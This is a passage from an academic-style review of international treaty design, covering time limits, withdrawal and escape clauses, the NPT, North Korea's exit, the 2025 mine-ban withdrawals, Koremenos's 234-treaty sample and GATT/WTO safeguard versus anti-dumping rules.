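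Using the 101 bilateral treaties, Copelovitch and Putnam also accounted for the number of earlier treaties between the two parties, which the original study had left out. Uncertainty predicted time limits only where the two states already had agreements with each other. An increase from 12 earlier treaties to 45 raised the probability of a time limit by 7 percent.

A time limit may be attractive when both sides expect to negotiate a successor treaty. Without that expectation, an end date exposes each side to a partner who may hold out for better terms or walk away. This explanation is more plausible than the idea that time limits are simply insurance against an unpredictable future. If they were, first-time partners should want them at least as much as old ones, because they know less about how their cooperation will turn out, but the reanalysis found no such pattern. If the first explanation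 is right, a time limit is often a sign of an established relationship, and states that are new to each other may need some other protection.

The United States and Taiwan cooperated on food aid for a decade through a series of short agreements. Koremenos's *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (2019) describes four of them, the last signed in 1967. Cotton appeared in all four, while tobacco and tallow were dropped from some of the later ones. The total value rose, fell and rose again, and the conditions became more precise.

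This example also suggests a difficulty for Copelovitch and Putnam. Two countries that keep replacing short-term agreements will accumulate many earlier treaties, so the number of those treaties may partly result from a preference for time limits rather than cause it. The effect is also small for an almost fourfold increase in the number of treaties. And dividing 101 treaties by uncertainty, duration and past dealings leaves small groups, so the absence of an effect among first-time partners is weaker evidence than its presence among established ones. The finding about uncertainty still seriously qualifies the 2005 result, which had appeared to apply to any pair of states.

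### The 25-year term of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The reanalysis covered only bilateral treaties, so it left out Koremenos's leading case, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has almost every country as a member. That treaty is also the clearest example of states disagreeing openly about how long a treaty should last.

Neither superpower wanted the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to have an end date. According to *Networked Nonproliferation*, the first American draft, in 1965, provided for indefinite duration, and the first Soviet draft, in 1967, for unlimited duration. American officials foresaw that countries without nuclear weapons would object to a permanent treaty that did not oblige the nuclear powers to halt their own arms race. The officials hoped that regular review conferences would satisfy these countries, but the conferences were not enough. America's European allies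 worried about the treaty's effects on their security and economies, and they expressly demanded the 25-year term.

The resulting clause required a conference 25 years after the treaty came into force, at which a majority of the parties would decide whether to continue it indefinitely or extend it for one or more fixed periods. Under an ordinary expiry date the treaty would have lapsed, but this clause did not offer that option. The majority's decision would also bind the minority, so the parties would not have to ratify a new treaty.

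The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty entered into force in 1970, and in May 1995 the parties extended it indefinitely without a vote. This sequence matches a model in Koremenos's *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001), in which states can choose no agreement, a permanent one, or a temporary one followed by a permanent one. The temporary agreement lets them learn how the gains are divided in practice. It is less useful when random events obscure the agreement's effects, because the parties then go to the trouble of renegotiating without having learned much.

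By 1995 the worried allies had experience to learn from, since West Germany and Japan, for example, had built large civil nuclear industries as members. But learning is not the only explanation for the extension. The United States lobbied hard for it, and the parties adopted it as part of a package with a stronger review process, a set of disarmament goals and a resolution on the Middle East. States without nuclear weapons were using the deadline to bargain, which fits F2, the conjecture linking flexibility to distribution problems, as well as F1. They gave up that leverage when they made the treaty permanent. The review conferences of 2005, 2015 and 2022 ended without an agreed final document, and at none of them did these states have a coming vote on the treaty's duration to bargain with.

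### A low-uncertainty treaty with an uncertain future

The 2005 coding classes security treaties as low in uncertainty. By that measure, the Non-Proliferation Treaty's time limit is evidence against F1, because it provides flexibility where states could supposedly foresee the consequences. In the case study, the same time limit is evidence for F1. These readings conflict, and the negotiating record makes the case study's more believable.

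The security category is too broad to have a single level of uncertainty. Many of the security agreements in Koremenos's later, larger sample implement the American Mutual Security Act of 1951, a foreign aid law, and have little in common with a worldwide bargain over nuclear weapons. Even arms control agreements between the same governments can differ in duration. On the same day in May 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty of unlimited duration on missile defences and a five-year agreement on offensive missiles. A single uncertainty score for the whole category cannot explain why only one of them had an end date.

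How much this damages the statistical result depends on the kind of error. Suppose that 80 percent of truly uncertain treaties have end dates and 30 percent of the others do. If the groups are the same size and coders randomly place a fifth of each in the wrong one, they will find 70 percent and 40 percent. Random errors make the relationship look weaker than it is, so a positive result despite these errors would be more impressive. Errors related to the treaty's subject are worse because they can create a relationship that does not exist. This can happen if economic treaties tend to have end dates for some unrelated reason, such as repayment schedules, and coders score economic subjects as uncertain.

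Koremenos tested the question again on a random sample of 234 treaties, using separate teams to code the problems and the provisions. Coders had to argue that a treaty met the threshold for high uncertainty, and 60 percent of the treaties met it. Koremenos reports that this larger test strongly supports the link between uncertainty and finite duration. Using separate teams prevents a coder from reading uncertainty into a treaty because it has an end date. But uncertainty and end dates could still both vary with the treaty's subject, or uncertainty could matter mainly between states with a history of agreements.

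### Short treaties and serious commitments

Julian Nyarko found that US treaties, which need the Senate's approval, stay in force longer than executive agreements, which do not go through that process. Nyarko inferred that treaties signal a stronger commitment. A government that promises something for five years may likewise seem less committed than one that promises it forever.

Koremenos objects that Nyarko treated every agreement that ended as a failure, including those the parties had meant to be temporary. Among the 76 agreements in the larger sample that involved the United States, executive agreements were far more likely to face high uncertainty and to have end dates. The United States may therefore have chosen executive agreements because their subjects needed frequent revision, not because it took these agreements less seriously.

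Koremenos's *(Re)discovering the continent*, the first chapter of the 2016 book on the larger sample, reports that the typical agreement has a finite duration. More than 80 percent of economic agreements do, as do just over half of environmental ones. States have to choose a finite duration deliberately, because under general treaty law an agreement that doesn't specify a duration continues indefinitely, and states are presumed to have no right to leave it.

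The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 illustrates how an end date can make a more demanding promise possible. It set export quotas to raise and steady the price of coffee, which importing countries were asked to help enforce. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, but African producers, whose output was growing quickly, did not. A permanent division would probably have been impossible to negotiate, but both sides could accept a temporary one. Members changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and between the first and last of these agreements Brazil's share fell from 39.2 to 30.8 percent.

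The United States also preferred a temporary arrangement, because it disliked cartels but feared that falling coffee prices would destabilise Latin America during the Cold War. Koremenos argues that the coffee agreement had more depth than the permanent convention against racial discrimination, meaning that it required states to depart further from what they would otherwise have done. Duration alone is therefore a poor measure of commitment.

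The end of the coffee quotas is harder to interpret. Koremenos treats it as a sign of success, since prices had stabilised, Latin American economies had diversified and the Cold War was over. But the quotas collapsed in 1989 because members could not agree on new ones, and prices then fell sharply. The problem had returned for many growers, though it may have been solved for the US government. A theory that counts renewal as successful adjustment and expiry as a problem solved needs an independent test for failure, because otherwise no outcome can count against it.

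### Notice periods and waiting periods

A state that cannot wait for an end date may be able to withdraw. In *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (2016), Koremenos reports that 70 percent of the 234 agreements have withdrawal provisions and 19 percent have escape clauses. Only thirteen agreements, about 6 percent, have no withdrawal provision, escape clause or time limit.

These figures help explain why looking for flexibility of any kind is a weak test of the theory. About 40 percent of the sample, or some 94 agreements, did not involve high uncertainty. Even if all thirteen rigid agreements were in that group, more than 85 percent of the group would still have at least one of the three provisions. States write some flexibility into almost all agreements, including those whose consequences they can foresee fairly well. Any systematic choice must therefore be about which provision to use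 and how to restrict it.

As Helfer explains, a right to leave encourages cautious states to join a treaty and to accept deeper commitments. Exit still needs to be restricted because, once states have joined, the right to leave makes each of them less willing to invest in complying, since a partner may quit when the obligations become inconvenient. But if exit is too hard, some states will stay out and others may break the rules when compliance becomes more burdensome.

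Negotiators mainly manage this trade-off with two kinds of delay. A waiting period prevents states from withdrawing until the treaty has been in force for a set time. A notice period is the time between a state's announcement that it will withdraw and the end of its obligations. The Paris Agreement on climate change has both. No party could give notice in its first three years, and withdrawal takes effect at least a year after notice. In a random sample of 142 treaties that Koremenos studied with Allison Nau, 60 percent had an exit clause, and the most common notice periods were six and twelve months. Almost all the human rights agreements had an exit clause, but more than half of the security agreements did not.

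Koremenos's *Flexibility provisions in the design of international law* (2016) describes notice periods and waiting periods as strikingly systematic, although some had dismissed withdrawal provisions as closing clauses that negotiators write without much thought. Helfer's *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit* (2019) summarises the main result, which is that agreements addressing enforcement problems tend to have longer notice periods, while those addressing commitment problems tend to have longer waiting periods. A commitment problem arises when a government will later be tempted to abandon a policy it sincerely favours now. For example, it may promise to protect a foreign company's factory and then want to seize the factory once it is built.

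In the repeated game described earlier, a state that could leave overnight would collect the temptation payoff before its partners reacted. If it has to give a round's notice, they can stop cooperating when it does, so it gains nothing from surprise. A waiting period addresses the other problem by holding a government to its promise during the years when investors most need protection. Neither delay stops a state willing to cheat in secret, so a notice period works only against governments that would rather leave lawfully than break the treaty.

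Long notice periods may also help to recruit members. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) gives two reasons to expect this. The right to withdraw insures a state against changed circumstances and the departure of others, while the delay protects it from a partner's sudden opportunism. This argument is theoretical, and the pattern in the clauses does not by itself show that these protections lead governments to join.

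### North Korea's withdrawal

The exit clause of the Non-Proliferation Treaty fits poorly with the finding on enforcement problems. The incentive to acquire nuclear weapons while others forgo them can be very strong, yet the notice period is only three months, when the shorter of the two common lengths is six. A likely reason is that governments will not accept a long delay when they believe their survival is at stake. To compensate for the short notice, the clause allows a state to leave only if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. The state must also describe those events to the other parties and the UN Security Council, whereas most exit clauses require no explanation.

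North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and gave notice of withdrawal in March 1993, during a dispute over inspections. In June, after talks with the United States, it suspended the withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving, and argued that it needed to give only one more day's notice because it had used up the rest of the notice period in 1993. The other parties have never agreed on whether this was valid. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006.

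When North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993, the notice period gave other governments time to negotiate before the exit was final. In 2003 they had almost no time. The requirement to explain the decision did not prevent the withdrawal, since the withdrawing state itself judges whether its supreme interests are in danger. One determined state's exit does not show that the clause is useless. A longer notice period might have deterred a less determined government, or it might have kept some countries from joining.

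### Withdrawals from the mine ban in 2025

States rarely left arms control treaties, so researchers had few cases to study until 2025, when Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Finland decided to leave the 1997 convention banning anti-personnel mines. No state had withdrawn from the convention before. All five cited the threat from Russia, which had invaded Ukraine in 2022 and had never joined the convention.

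The convention has no end date. A member may leave by giving six months' notice and a full explanation of its reasons. If it is at war when the notice period ends, the withdrawal does not take effect until the war is over. All five withdrawals are now in force.

| Country | Gave formal notice | Withdrawal took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
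| Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

These governments left because the world had changed in a way they had not expected when they joined, which is the kind of shock F1 concerns. The case is further evidence that security treaties should not all be classed as low-uncertainty. It also shows that a lawful exit can be slow to take practical effect, since Finland had destroyed about a million mines as a member and did not regain that stockpile when the notice period ended.

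The drafters wrote the wartime rule to keep members in the treaty during wars, when governments are most likely to want mines. But the rule also gives a threatened country a reason to leave early. Finland had to decide while it was still at peace, because after an attack it would have been too late to withdraw. The rule may therefore have brought forward the departure of countries that could see a war coming.

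Ukraine was already at war and could not use the exit clause, so in July 2025 it notified the UN that it was suspending the convention's operation. The convention has no escape clause that permits this, and several other members dispute Ukraine's right to do it.

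## A random sample of 234 treaties

The research on time limits and notice periods is part of a wider project that also covers disputes, punishment, monitoring and voting. Koremenos reported the results for the full sample of 234 agreements in the book *The Continent of International Law*.

### Choosing and coding the treaties

The agreements come from the United Nations Treaty Series, the UN's published register. States cannot invoke an unregistered agreement before a UN body, so they have a good reason to register what they sign. Koremenos listed the agreements under the register's headings for four subject areas, put each list in random order and checked the agreements one by one. She excluded agreements that only arranged other negotiations, or that only carried out or extended an earlier agreement. She also excluded any too vague for an observer to judge performance, and any between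 a single state and an international organisation. The final sample has 103 economic agreements, 43 environmental, 41 on human rights and 47 on security.

*The Continent of International Law* described the coding in 2009, when the sample had 145 treaties. After nine months of training, at least two coders independently answered more than 500 questions about each treaty's provisions. They disagreed on about 15 questions per treaty, or 4 percent of those with quantitative answers, and resolved the differences with Koremenos.

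A separate team, which included Koremenos, judged what problems each treaty addressed. They researched the treaty's subject and the history between the parties, and considered its aims but not its procedures. They could choose several problems for one treaty, from a longer list than the 2001 framework's. The additions include commitment problems, the export of norms to other countries, and coordination, where states mainly need to settle on the same arrangement.

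For example, the coders examined a 1974 agreement between Denmark and Sweden to protect the Öresund, the strait between them, from pollution. They found uncertainty about behaviour, because most discharges of waste water are invisible to the naked eye. They found uncertainty about the state of the world, because neither government knew how much pollution the strait could take before the damage became permanent. They also found an enforcement problem, because towns and factories on both sides would save money by treating less of their waste.

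*The Continent of International Law* reports an enforcement problem in 30 percent of the agreements in the full sample. Most treaties therefore do not involve the strong incentive to cheat that is central to much of the theory of cooperation.

### Settling disputes

About half of the 234 agreements have provisions for settling disputes. The share is under a third for environmental agreements and about twice that for human rights agreements. Some provisions only encourage friendly talks, while others require the parties to accept a court's ruling. According to *(Re)discovering the continent*, 80 percent of the agreements with formal procedures also encourage informal settlement.

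In *If Only Half of International Agreements Have Dispute Resolution Provisions*, Koremenos (2007) used the earlier sample to test when states include such provisions. They were more common in treaties that addressed uncertainty, an incentive to cheat or a commitment problem. The book adds that states use courts and arbitrators when the problem is an incentive to cheat or a commitment that a government may later regret, and informal talks when neither side can tell what the other has done.

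Koremenos (2008) found in *When, What, and Why do States Choose to Delegate?* that giving disputes to an outside body is also the most common form of delegation. Almost half of the agreements delegated some task. Delegation to existing outside bodies increased with enforcement problems, uncertainty, the number of parties and the differences between them. This supports C3 and C4, the conjectures linking centralization to the number of parties and to enforcement problems. The support matters more for C4, because the evidence for it was weak in 2001.

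The result of a related test depended on how completeness was measured. A treaty that leaves many situations unaddressed should have a greater need for a court to fill the gaps. Koremenos first measured completeness by adding up scores for a treaty's precision, length, annexes, references to other treaties and the simplicity of its problem. The correlation between completeness and delegation to courts or arbitrators was −0.03, or almost zero. She then used factor analysis, a statistical method that gives more weight to components that vary together, and the correlation became −0.45. Koremenos prefers the second measure because it should contain less error. That is reasonable, but the relationship is not yet well established, since it appears under only one of two sensible measures.

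### Punishment

*What's Left Out and Why?* (Koremenos 2012) found that 77 of the 234 agreements, or 33 percent, had clauses that provided for punishing violations. Only six offered help to parties that had difficulty complying, and only one offered rewards.

Koremenos then estimated how each problem changes the probability that a treaty has a punishment clause. On average, an enforcement problem raised it by 30 percentage points and a commitment problem by 42 points. A bilateral treaty was 20 points less likely to have one than a multilateral treaty, perhaps because two states can retaliate against each other without arranging it in advance. Uncertainty about behaviour raised the probability by 12 points, but this effect was not statistically significant.

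These averages combine subjects that differ greatly. The last three columns of the table below are calculated from the same estimates, for a multilateral treaty whose members can observe each other's behaviour.

| Subject | Share of sampled treaties with a punishment clause | Predicted probability with neither problem | With an enforcement problem only | With a commitment problem only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
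| Economics | 46% | 45% | 80% | 89% |
| Environment | 9% | 2% | 13% | 23% |
| Human rights | 44% | 18% | 53% | 68% |
| Security | 17% | 14% | 46% | 62% |

An incentive to cheat more than triples the probability that a multilateral security treaty has a punishment clause, but even then the treaty is slightly more likely to lack one than to have one. For a bilateral security treaty with the same problem, the estimated probability is only 14 percent. Environmental treaties seldom provide for punishment, whatever the problem. Koremenos expected economic treaties to have the most punishment clauses, because punishing a trading partner can pay for itself, while punishing a government for abusing its own citizens is costly and brings no material gain.

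Koremenos treats punishment as a form of wider scope, so the results are good evidence for S3, the conjecture that states widen an agreement's scope when the incentive to cheat is strong. The model classifies 85 percent of the treaties correctly, compared with 67 percent for guessing that no treaty has a punishment clause.

Koremenos defines punishment broadly, however. A treaty qualifies if it gives states a right to complain to the UN Security Council. The Biological Weapons Convention therefore counts, although any of the five permanent members can veto action against itself or an ally. A test of whether states create punishments they can actually impose would need a stricter definition.

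Fourteen agreements have no punishment clause even though the model gives each a probability of at least 50 percent of having one. Half of these concern human rights, including the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Koremenos suggests that states may have understood that violations would bring punishment without writing this into the text. One of the fourteen, the convention against the financing of terrorism, does not mention the Security Council, but the Council later passed a resolution that effectively enforces it.

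If this is right, states should leave punishment informal more often when they differ too much to agree on the details. The evidence is mixed. The fourteen treaties had more varied members by two measures of democracy, but not by a third, and their members' voting records in the UN General Assembly were not significantly more varied. The measures use the gap between a treaty's two most dissimilar members, which tends to grow as more states join. Since most of the fourteen are multilateral and most treaties in the earlier sample were bilateral, the result may partly reflect the number of members.

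Informal punishment also makes the theory harder to refute. A treaty with a punishment clause fits the theory, but so does a treaty without one if its members had an unwritten understanding about punishment. This explanation needs separate evidence of that understanding, as in the terrorism case. The model also errs in the opposite direction, since by the same count 22 treaties have punishment clauses where it put the probability of one below 50 percent.

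### Monitoring and the correction to C1

C1 predicts more centralization when states cannot observe each other's behaviour. Koremenos (2016) corrected this prediction after studying the larger sample. *Monitoring provisions* reports that high uncertainty about behaviour makes states more likely to set up some system for collecting information, but the system need not be centralized, since governments can report on themselves. Whether states choose self-reporting or an outside monitor depends on whether they also have an incentive to cheat.

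Whether a self-report can be trusted depends on the reporter's motives. Suppose two countries agree on a standard for testing food, and neither would gain by secretly departing from it. They can't see inside each other's laboratories, but neither has a reason to lie, so an annual report is enough. Now suppose a country would gain 3 by secretly violating the agreement, but getting caught would leave it 5 worse off than complying. A country that cheats will also file a false report, because an honest one would reveal the violation.

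An outside monitor changes the calculation if it detects violations often enough. Let *p* be the probability of detection. Cheating stops paying when

3(1 − *p*) < 5*p*, or *p* > 3/8.

The monitor therefore needs to catch a little over 37 percent of violations. If a heavier penalty raised the loss from 5 to 9, a detection rate above 25 percent would be enough. Monitoring and punishment can partly replace each other, although no penalty deters violations when the chance of detection is zero.

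The corrected conjecture fits Morrow's account of the prisoner of war treaties better than the original did, because a captor has reasons to hide bad treatment and its own reports would not reassure anyone.

Just over half of the agreements provide for monitoring according to the book's first chapter, or 60 percent according to its chapter on monitoring. None of the monetary agreements has a monitoring system, but 89 percent of the disarmament agreements do. An intergovernmental organisation takes part in the monitoring in 63 percent of disarmament agreements, compared with less than a quarter of other security agreements, which is another reason not to treat security as a single category.

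These shares alone do not confirm the correction, because disarmament differs from monetary policy in many ways besides hidden behaviour and the incentive to cheat. The stronger evidence is that the two problems together affect who does the monitoring. The results on disputes and punishment also support the correction. Hidden behaviour alone is associated with informal talks rather than courts, and has no clear effect on punishment clauses.

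### Unequal power and equal votes

In Koremenos's larger sample, treaties between states of unequal power often have unequal rules on monitoring and punishment, but weighted voting is not common in them. V2, the conjecture that large contributors get more say, does not predict this result on control.

States can make a treaty unequal without unequal voting rules, so a researcher who looks only at voting rules will miss some of the inequality. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, requires inspections of countries without nuclear weapons but not of the five recognised nuclear powers. Leaving punishment to the Security Council has a similar effect, because the permanent members can veto it even if the treaty itself treats all parties alike.

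Most agreements do not create an intergovernmental body, so they have few collective decisions to vote on. Studying voting more closely requires a sample of organisations. *Balancing design objectives* (Blake and Payton, 2015) compiled the voting rules of 266 intergovernmental organisations and sorted them into three types. Under unanimity, every member has a veto. Under majority rule, members have equal votes and none can block a decision alone. Under weighted voting, some members have more votes than others, as in the IMF.

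Blake and Payton argue that each voting rule serves some aims at the expense of others. Weighted votes help attract states whose money or power the organisation needs. Majority rule lets an organisation act quickly but may drive away states that expect to lose. Unanimity protects every member and makes compliance more likely, because no state has to carry out a decision it opposed, but can also lead to deadlock.

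This helps explain why a powerful state might accept formally equal votes. When bauxite producers set up an association, Australia was the only developed country among the founders and feared that the others would outvote it. To secure its membership, the founders agreed that decisions would require unanimity. Australia's importance got it a veto, as V2's reasoning suggests, but every other founder got one too. A study that measured control by the inequality of votes would count this case against V2.

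Formal voting rules can also matter when nobody votes. The IMF's executive board often decides by consensus, but its members know who would win a vote. A large country may also get its way under equal votes because others need its market or money. The absence of weighted voting is therefore weak evidence that power did not shape an agreement. Koremenos found that delegation was unrelated to whether a superpower had signed, which is more direct evidence against a simple theory of power, though only for delegation.

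### The limits of the sample

Koremenos sampled treaties at random within each of four subject areas of one register, so the overall percentages depend on how many she drew from each area. Economic agreements make up 44 percent of the sample. If all four subjects counted equally, the share with punishment clauses would fall from 33 to 29 percent. The share with some kind of flexibility, 96 percent, depends less on the mix, because a feature that almost every treaty has cannot be rare in any large group.

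The register also leaves out informal cooperation, such as the G7's, and secret understandings. States may prefer these when a subject is especially sensitive or changes quickly, and their design may follow different rules. For registered treaties, the coders recorded only what the text provides, so they would miss monitoring by campaign groups that the treaty does not mention. Research on the sample found that such groups tend to add to the official monitoring.

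Many of the agreements are minor. Koremenos argues for including them because scholars should not decide in advance which cooperation matters, and because an obscure agreement between two poor countries may improve many lives. This is right for a theory meant to cover all treaties, but it gives a two-page agreement on fighting locusts the same weight as one that creates a global organisation. A pattern driven by routine bilateral deals may not hold for a major multilateral treaty. The estimates for punishment allow for an average difference between bilateral and multilateral treaties, but they do not show whether an enforcement problem has the same effect in both.

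Some treaties, such as investment treaties, also resemble one another because governments start from a standard text. If most investment treaties address the same problems and contain the same arbitration clause, researchers may learn little more from twenty of them than from one. Koremenos (2016), in *Conclusion*, responds that states do not simply copy their final clauses, since withdrawal provisions vary systematically with the problems the treaties address. That answers the charge of wholesale copying, but it does not make near-identical treaties independent of each other.

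The judgements about cooperation problems are the weakest part of the data. Coders recorded each problem as high or low, so a modest incentive to cheat that just reaches "high" counts the same as an overwhelming one. The 4 percent disagreement rate covers only the provisions, where coders could usually find the answer in the text. It is much harder to judge whether Mauritius wanted to bind its future governments when it signed an investment treaty with France in 1973. The coders thought it did, citing the country's ethnic divisions and dependence on sugar. Using separate teams stops a coder from inferring this motive from the arbitration clause, but a coder who knows what investment treaties are usually for may infer it anyway.

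### Failed negotiations

The sample contains no failed negotiations, although negotiations often fail. *What Can We Learn from Failed Economic Negotiations?* (Konken and Lee 2020) found that 33 percent of the investment treaty negotiations begun by the United States and Canada failed, as did 50 percent of their trade negotiations.

Failed negotiations can create a pattern among treaties that nobody intended. Suppose negotiators draft 100 treaties with a strong incentive to cheat and 100 with a weak one, and propose outside inspectors in half of each group. All the drafts with a weak incentive become treaties, so half of those treaties have inspectors. Of the drafts with a strong incentive, 40 of the 50 with inspectors become treaties, but only 10 of the 50 without them do, so 80 percent of those treaties have inspectors. A researcher who studied only the treaties would conclude that negotiators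 propose inspectors more often when the incentive to cheat is strong, although they proposed them equally often in both groups.

Koremenos (2016) gives two replies in the book's third appendix, *Selection issues in international cooperation data sets*, drawing on a 2014 paper she wrote with Smith. First, she argues that critics often mistake the population a study is about. If the theory concerns agreements that states conclude, a random sample of concluded agreements is the right one, and failed talks are irrelevant. Second, she argues that even when the population of interest is wider, the observed agreements may be a random subset of it with respect to the relationship under study, in which case the findings still apply to the whole population.

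The first reply works for the claim that the provisions of existing treaties match their problems. In the example, inspectors are more common in treaties whose members have a strong incentive to cheat, however that came about. The reply does not work for the further claim that negotiators chose the provisions to fit the problems, because that claim also covers talks that failed.

The second reply is hard to reconcile with Koremenos's theory. She argues that states will often not ratify an agreement that lacks the right provisions, and that under high uncertainty an agreement may be possible only if its duration is finite. If so, failure depends on how well the design fits the problem, which is the relationship under study, and the surviving treaties are not a random subset. *The Continent of International Law* lists sensitivity analyses for the finite-duration results in its appendix, but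 these cannot show how failed talks would change the results on monitoring or punishment.

Governments trying to negotiate a new treaty also need to know about talks that failed. Rivals with the most to hide may refuse inspectors and abandon the talks, and a sample of concluded treaties would leave those cases out. The finding that existing disarmament agreements usually provide for monitoring therefore describes only successful talks, and negotiators cannot use it to estimate how often insisting on monitoring ended talks.

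## Escape clauses in world trade rules

Only about a fifth of the treaties in Koremenos's sample have an escape clause, but the world trade rules contain several. Governments have used them thousands of times, so researchers can study how escape clauses work in practice as well as why negotiators wrote them.

Members of the GATT, and since 1995 of the WTO, promise to keep their tariffs on particular goods below agreed ceilings. Article XIX of the GATT, the safeguard clause, lets a member temporarily exceed a ceiling if imports are causing serious injury to one of its industries. The foreign exporters may have done nothing wrong, so under the original rules the importing country owed their governments compensation, usually a lower tariff on something else. If it offered too little, those governments could raise their own tariffs by an equivalent amount.

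Anti-dumping duties let a member protect an industry with fewer obligations than a safeguard. A member may impose them on imports that foreign companies sell at less than "fair value" if the imports harm domestic producers. The rules treat dumping as unfair, so the importing country owes no compensation. It can also target a single exporting country, whereas a safeguard is supposed to apply to every supplier.

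In practice, governments are also more likely to impose anti-dumping duties when imports surge. Bown and Crowley (2013) found that a one standard deviation increase in the recent growth of imports from a country made a US anti-dumping duty 35 percent more likely. This is what one would expect if governments used anti-dumping duties as an escape clause, but it doesn't prove that the claim of unfairness is a pretext, since dumping can itself cause a surge.

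### Why using the clause must cost something

*The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) models two countries that have agreed to keep tariffs low. Each government cares about consumers, tariff revenue and the profits of domestic firms. The weight it gives to profits changes unpredictably, for example when a recession or a new technology makes an industry lobby harder. Each government knows how much pressure it faces now, but not how much the other faces or what either will face later.

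If a treaty has no escape clause and any violation ends cooperation for good, it has to survive the strongest pressure to violate it that either government will ever face. In the repeated game described earlier, with R = 3 and P = 1, a temptation of 4 required a discount factor of 0.33. If the temptation rises to 9 in one exceptional year, the required discount factor that year is (9−3)/(9−1), or 0.75. A government that would comply in every ordinary year may therefore violate the treaty in the exceptional year and end the agreement.

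An escape clause gives the government a third option, which is to raise its tariff, pay a fee and return to the agreement in the next period. Its partner tolerates this because the partner may want to do the same one day.

The size of the fee affects whether a government complies, quits or uses the clause. In a simplified example, a government's gain from raising tariffs in each period is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 10, and future cooperation is worth 6 to it. If it complies, it keeps the 6. If it quits, it takes the gain and loses the 6. If it uses the clause, it takes the gain, pays the fee and keeps the 6. It therefore prefers the clause to complying when the gain is larger than the fee, and to quitting when the fee is less than 6.

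| | Complies | Uses the clause | Quits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clause | 60% | – | 40% |
| Fee of 1 | 10% | 90% | 0% |
| Fee of 5 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Fee of 7 | 60% | 0% | 40% |

Without an escape clause, the government has less than an 8 percent chance of staying in the agreement for five periods. If using the clause carries a fee of 5, the government stays indefinitely, although it raises tariffs in half of all periods. With a fee of 1 it also stays, but it hardly ever complies. A fee of 7 makes the clause useless, because quitting costs only 6.

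The example keeps the value of future cooperation at 6 whatever the fee. In the full model, this value depends on the fee, because the partner will also use the clause often if the fee is low. Suppose the partner loses 8 from each tariff increase. With no agreement, both countries raise tariffs in every period. Each gains 5 on average from its own tariffs and loses 8 from its partner's, for a net loss of 3. With an agreement and a fee of 5, the average net loss is 2.75. With a fee of 1, it is 3.15, so both countries would be better off without the agreement.

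These losses are large partly because nobody receives the fee in the model. If the partner received the fee, as it would under the GATT's compensation rule, the net loss with a fee of 5 would fall from 2.75 to 0.25. The form of payment for using the clause may therefore matter as much as the amount.

Rosendorff and Milner draw three conclusions. Escape clauses are more valuable when domestic pressure is harder to predict, which is their version of F1. The fee for using one should be high enough to discourage casual use but low enough that a government under heavy pressure would rather pay it than quit the agreement. Escape clauses also make the original agreement easier to reach, which is the reasoning behind F2.

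They also show that an agreement with an escape clause can survive no matter how little governments value the future, provided the fee for using it is low enough. This result means less than it seems to, because as the fee approaches zero, governments use the clause almost all the time and the agreement requires almost nothing of them.

The model is also limited to two identical countries. Koremenos and colleagues point out that larger groups may need further provisions, such as limits on membership, because it is harder to tell who is using the clause properly and to threaten punishment credibly. Rosendorff and Milner leave unequal countries to later research, but they expect that a government easily influenced by special interests would want a lower fee.

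### How often countries use each clause

If the model is right, governments should use the less burdensome clauses more often. The GATT record fits this prediction well. Members invoked the safeguard clause only 150 times between 1950 and 1994, but used anti-dumping provisions more than 2,000 times after 1970. In the United States, companies never filed more than about eleven safeguard petitions a year, while petitions for anti-dumping and anti-subsidy duties averaged 92 a year in the early 1980s.

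Besides compensation, safeguards require proof of "serious" injury, which is a higher standard than anti-dumping cases have to meet. Wendy Hansen and Thomas Prusa attributed the American pattern to companies' better chances of winning anti-dumping cases. Rosendorff and Milner replied that safeguard petitions fail because the government must give up a lot to grant them. Both explanations fit the model if its fee includes the burden of proof, but then we can't tell from the record how much compensation alone deterred governments.

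Governments also got around the safeguard clause by pressing exporting countries to limit their own sales. These limits were known as voluntary export restraints. Exporters often agreed because scarcity raised prices and they kept the extra revenue, which in effect compensated them without the formal procedure.

In the negotiations that created the WTO, members banned voluntary export restraints and gave up the right to retaliate against a safeguard during its first three years. Rosendorff and Milner interpret these changes as a deliberate attempt by officials to draw governments back to the safeguard clause by making it less burdensome relative to the alternatives.

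The change seems to have worked only in part. Kucik (2010), in *The Political Economy of Designing International Trade Institutions*, counted up to 170 safeguard actions since 1995, or about eleven a year. There were three or four a year under the GATT, though the WTO also has more members. Over the same period since 1995, governments took almost 2,200 anti-dumping actions. The safeguard count may be incomplete because, as Bown (2002) notes in *Why are safeguards under the WTO so unpopular?*, textiles, agriculture and services have their own safeguard provisions, but the gap between safeguard and anti-dumping actions is far too large for these provisions to explain.

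The evidence that unpredictable pressure leads to escape clauses is weaker. Rosendorff and Milner did not measure uncertainty. They observed that the main users of these provisions were the United States, Canada, the European Union and Australia, and suggested that voters in democracies punish leaders more readily for economic shocks. But according to figures that Kucik cites, those four accounted for nearly 88 percent of anti-dumping use in 1990 and less than half by 1997, as other countries adopted similar laws. Many of these countries had already been targets themselves, which suggests that they adopted the laws partly to retaliate and not only as insurance.

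Rosendorff and Milner also compare trade with arms control, where treaties often let a state withdraw but seldom let it suspend its obligations. They suggest that leaders face fewer surprises from domestic lobbies over weapons than over imports. Another possible explanation is that the harm to the other side is harder to offset. A country can compensate its partner for a year of steel tariffs by lowering other tariffs, but it would struggle to compensate a rival for a year of unrestricted missile production, because the missiles would still exist when the year ended.

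### Do countries with an escape clause promise more?

The theory also implies that governments will make bigger commitments if they know they can suspend them. Kucik and Reinhardt (2008) tested this in *Does Flexibility Promote Cooperation?* by comparing countries with and without a domestic anti-dumping law, which a country needs before it can impose anti-dumping duties.

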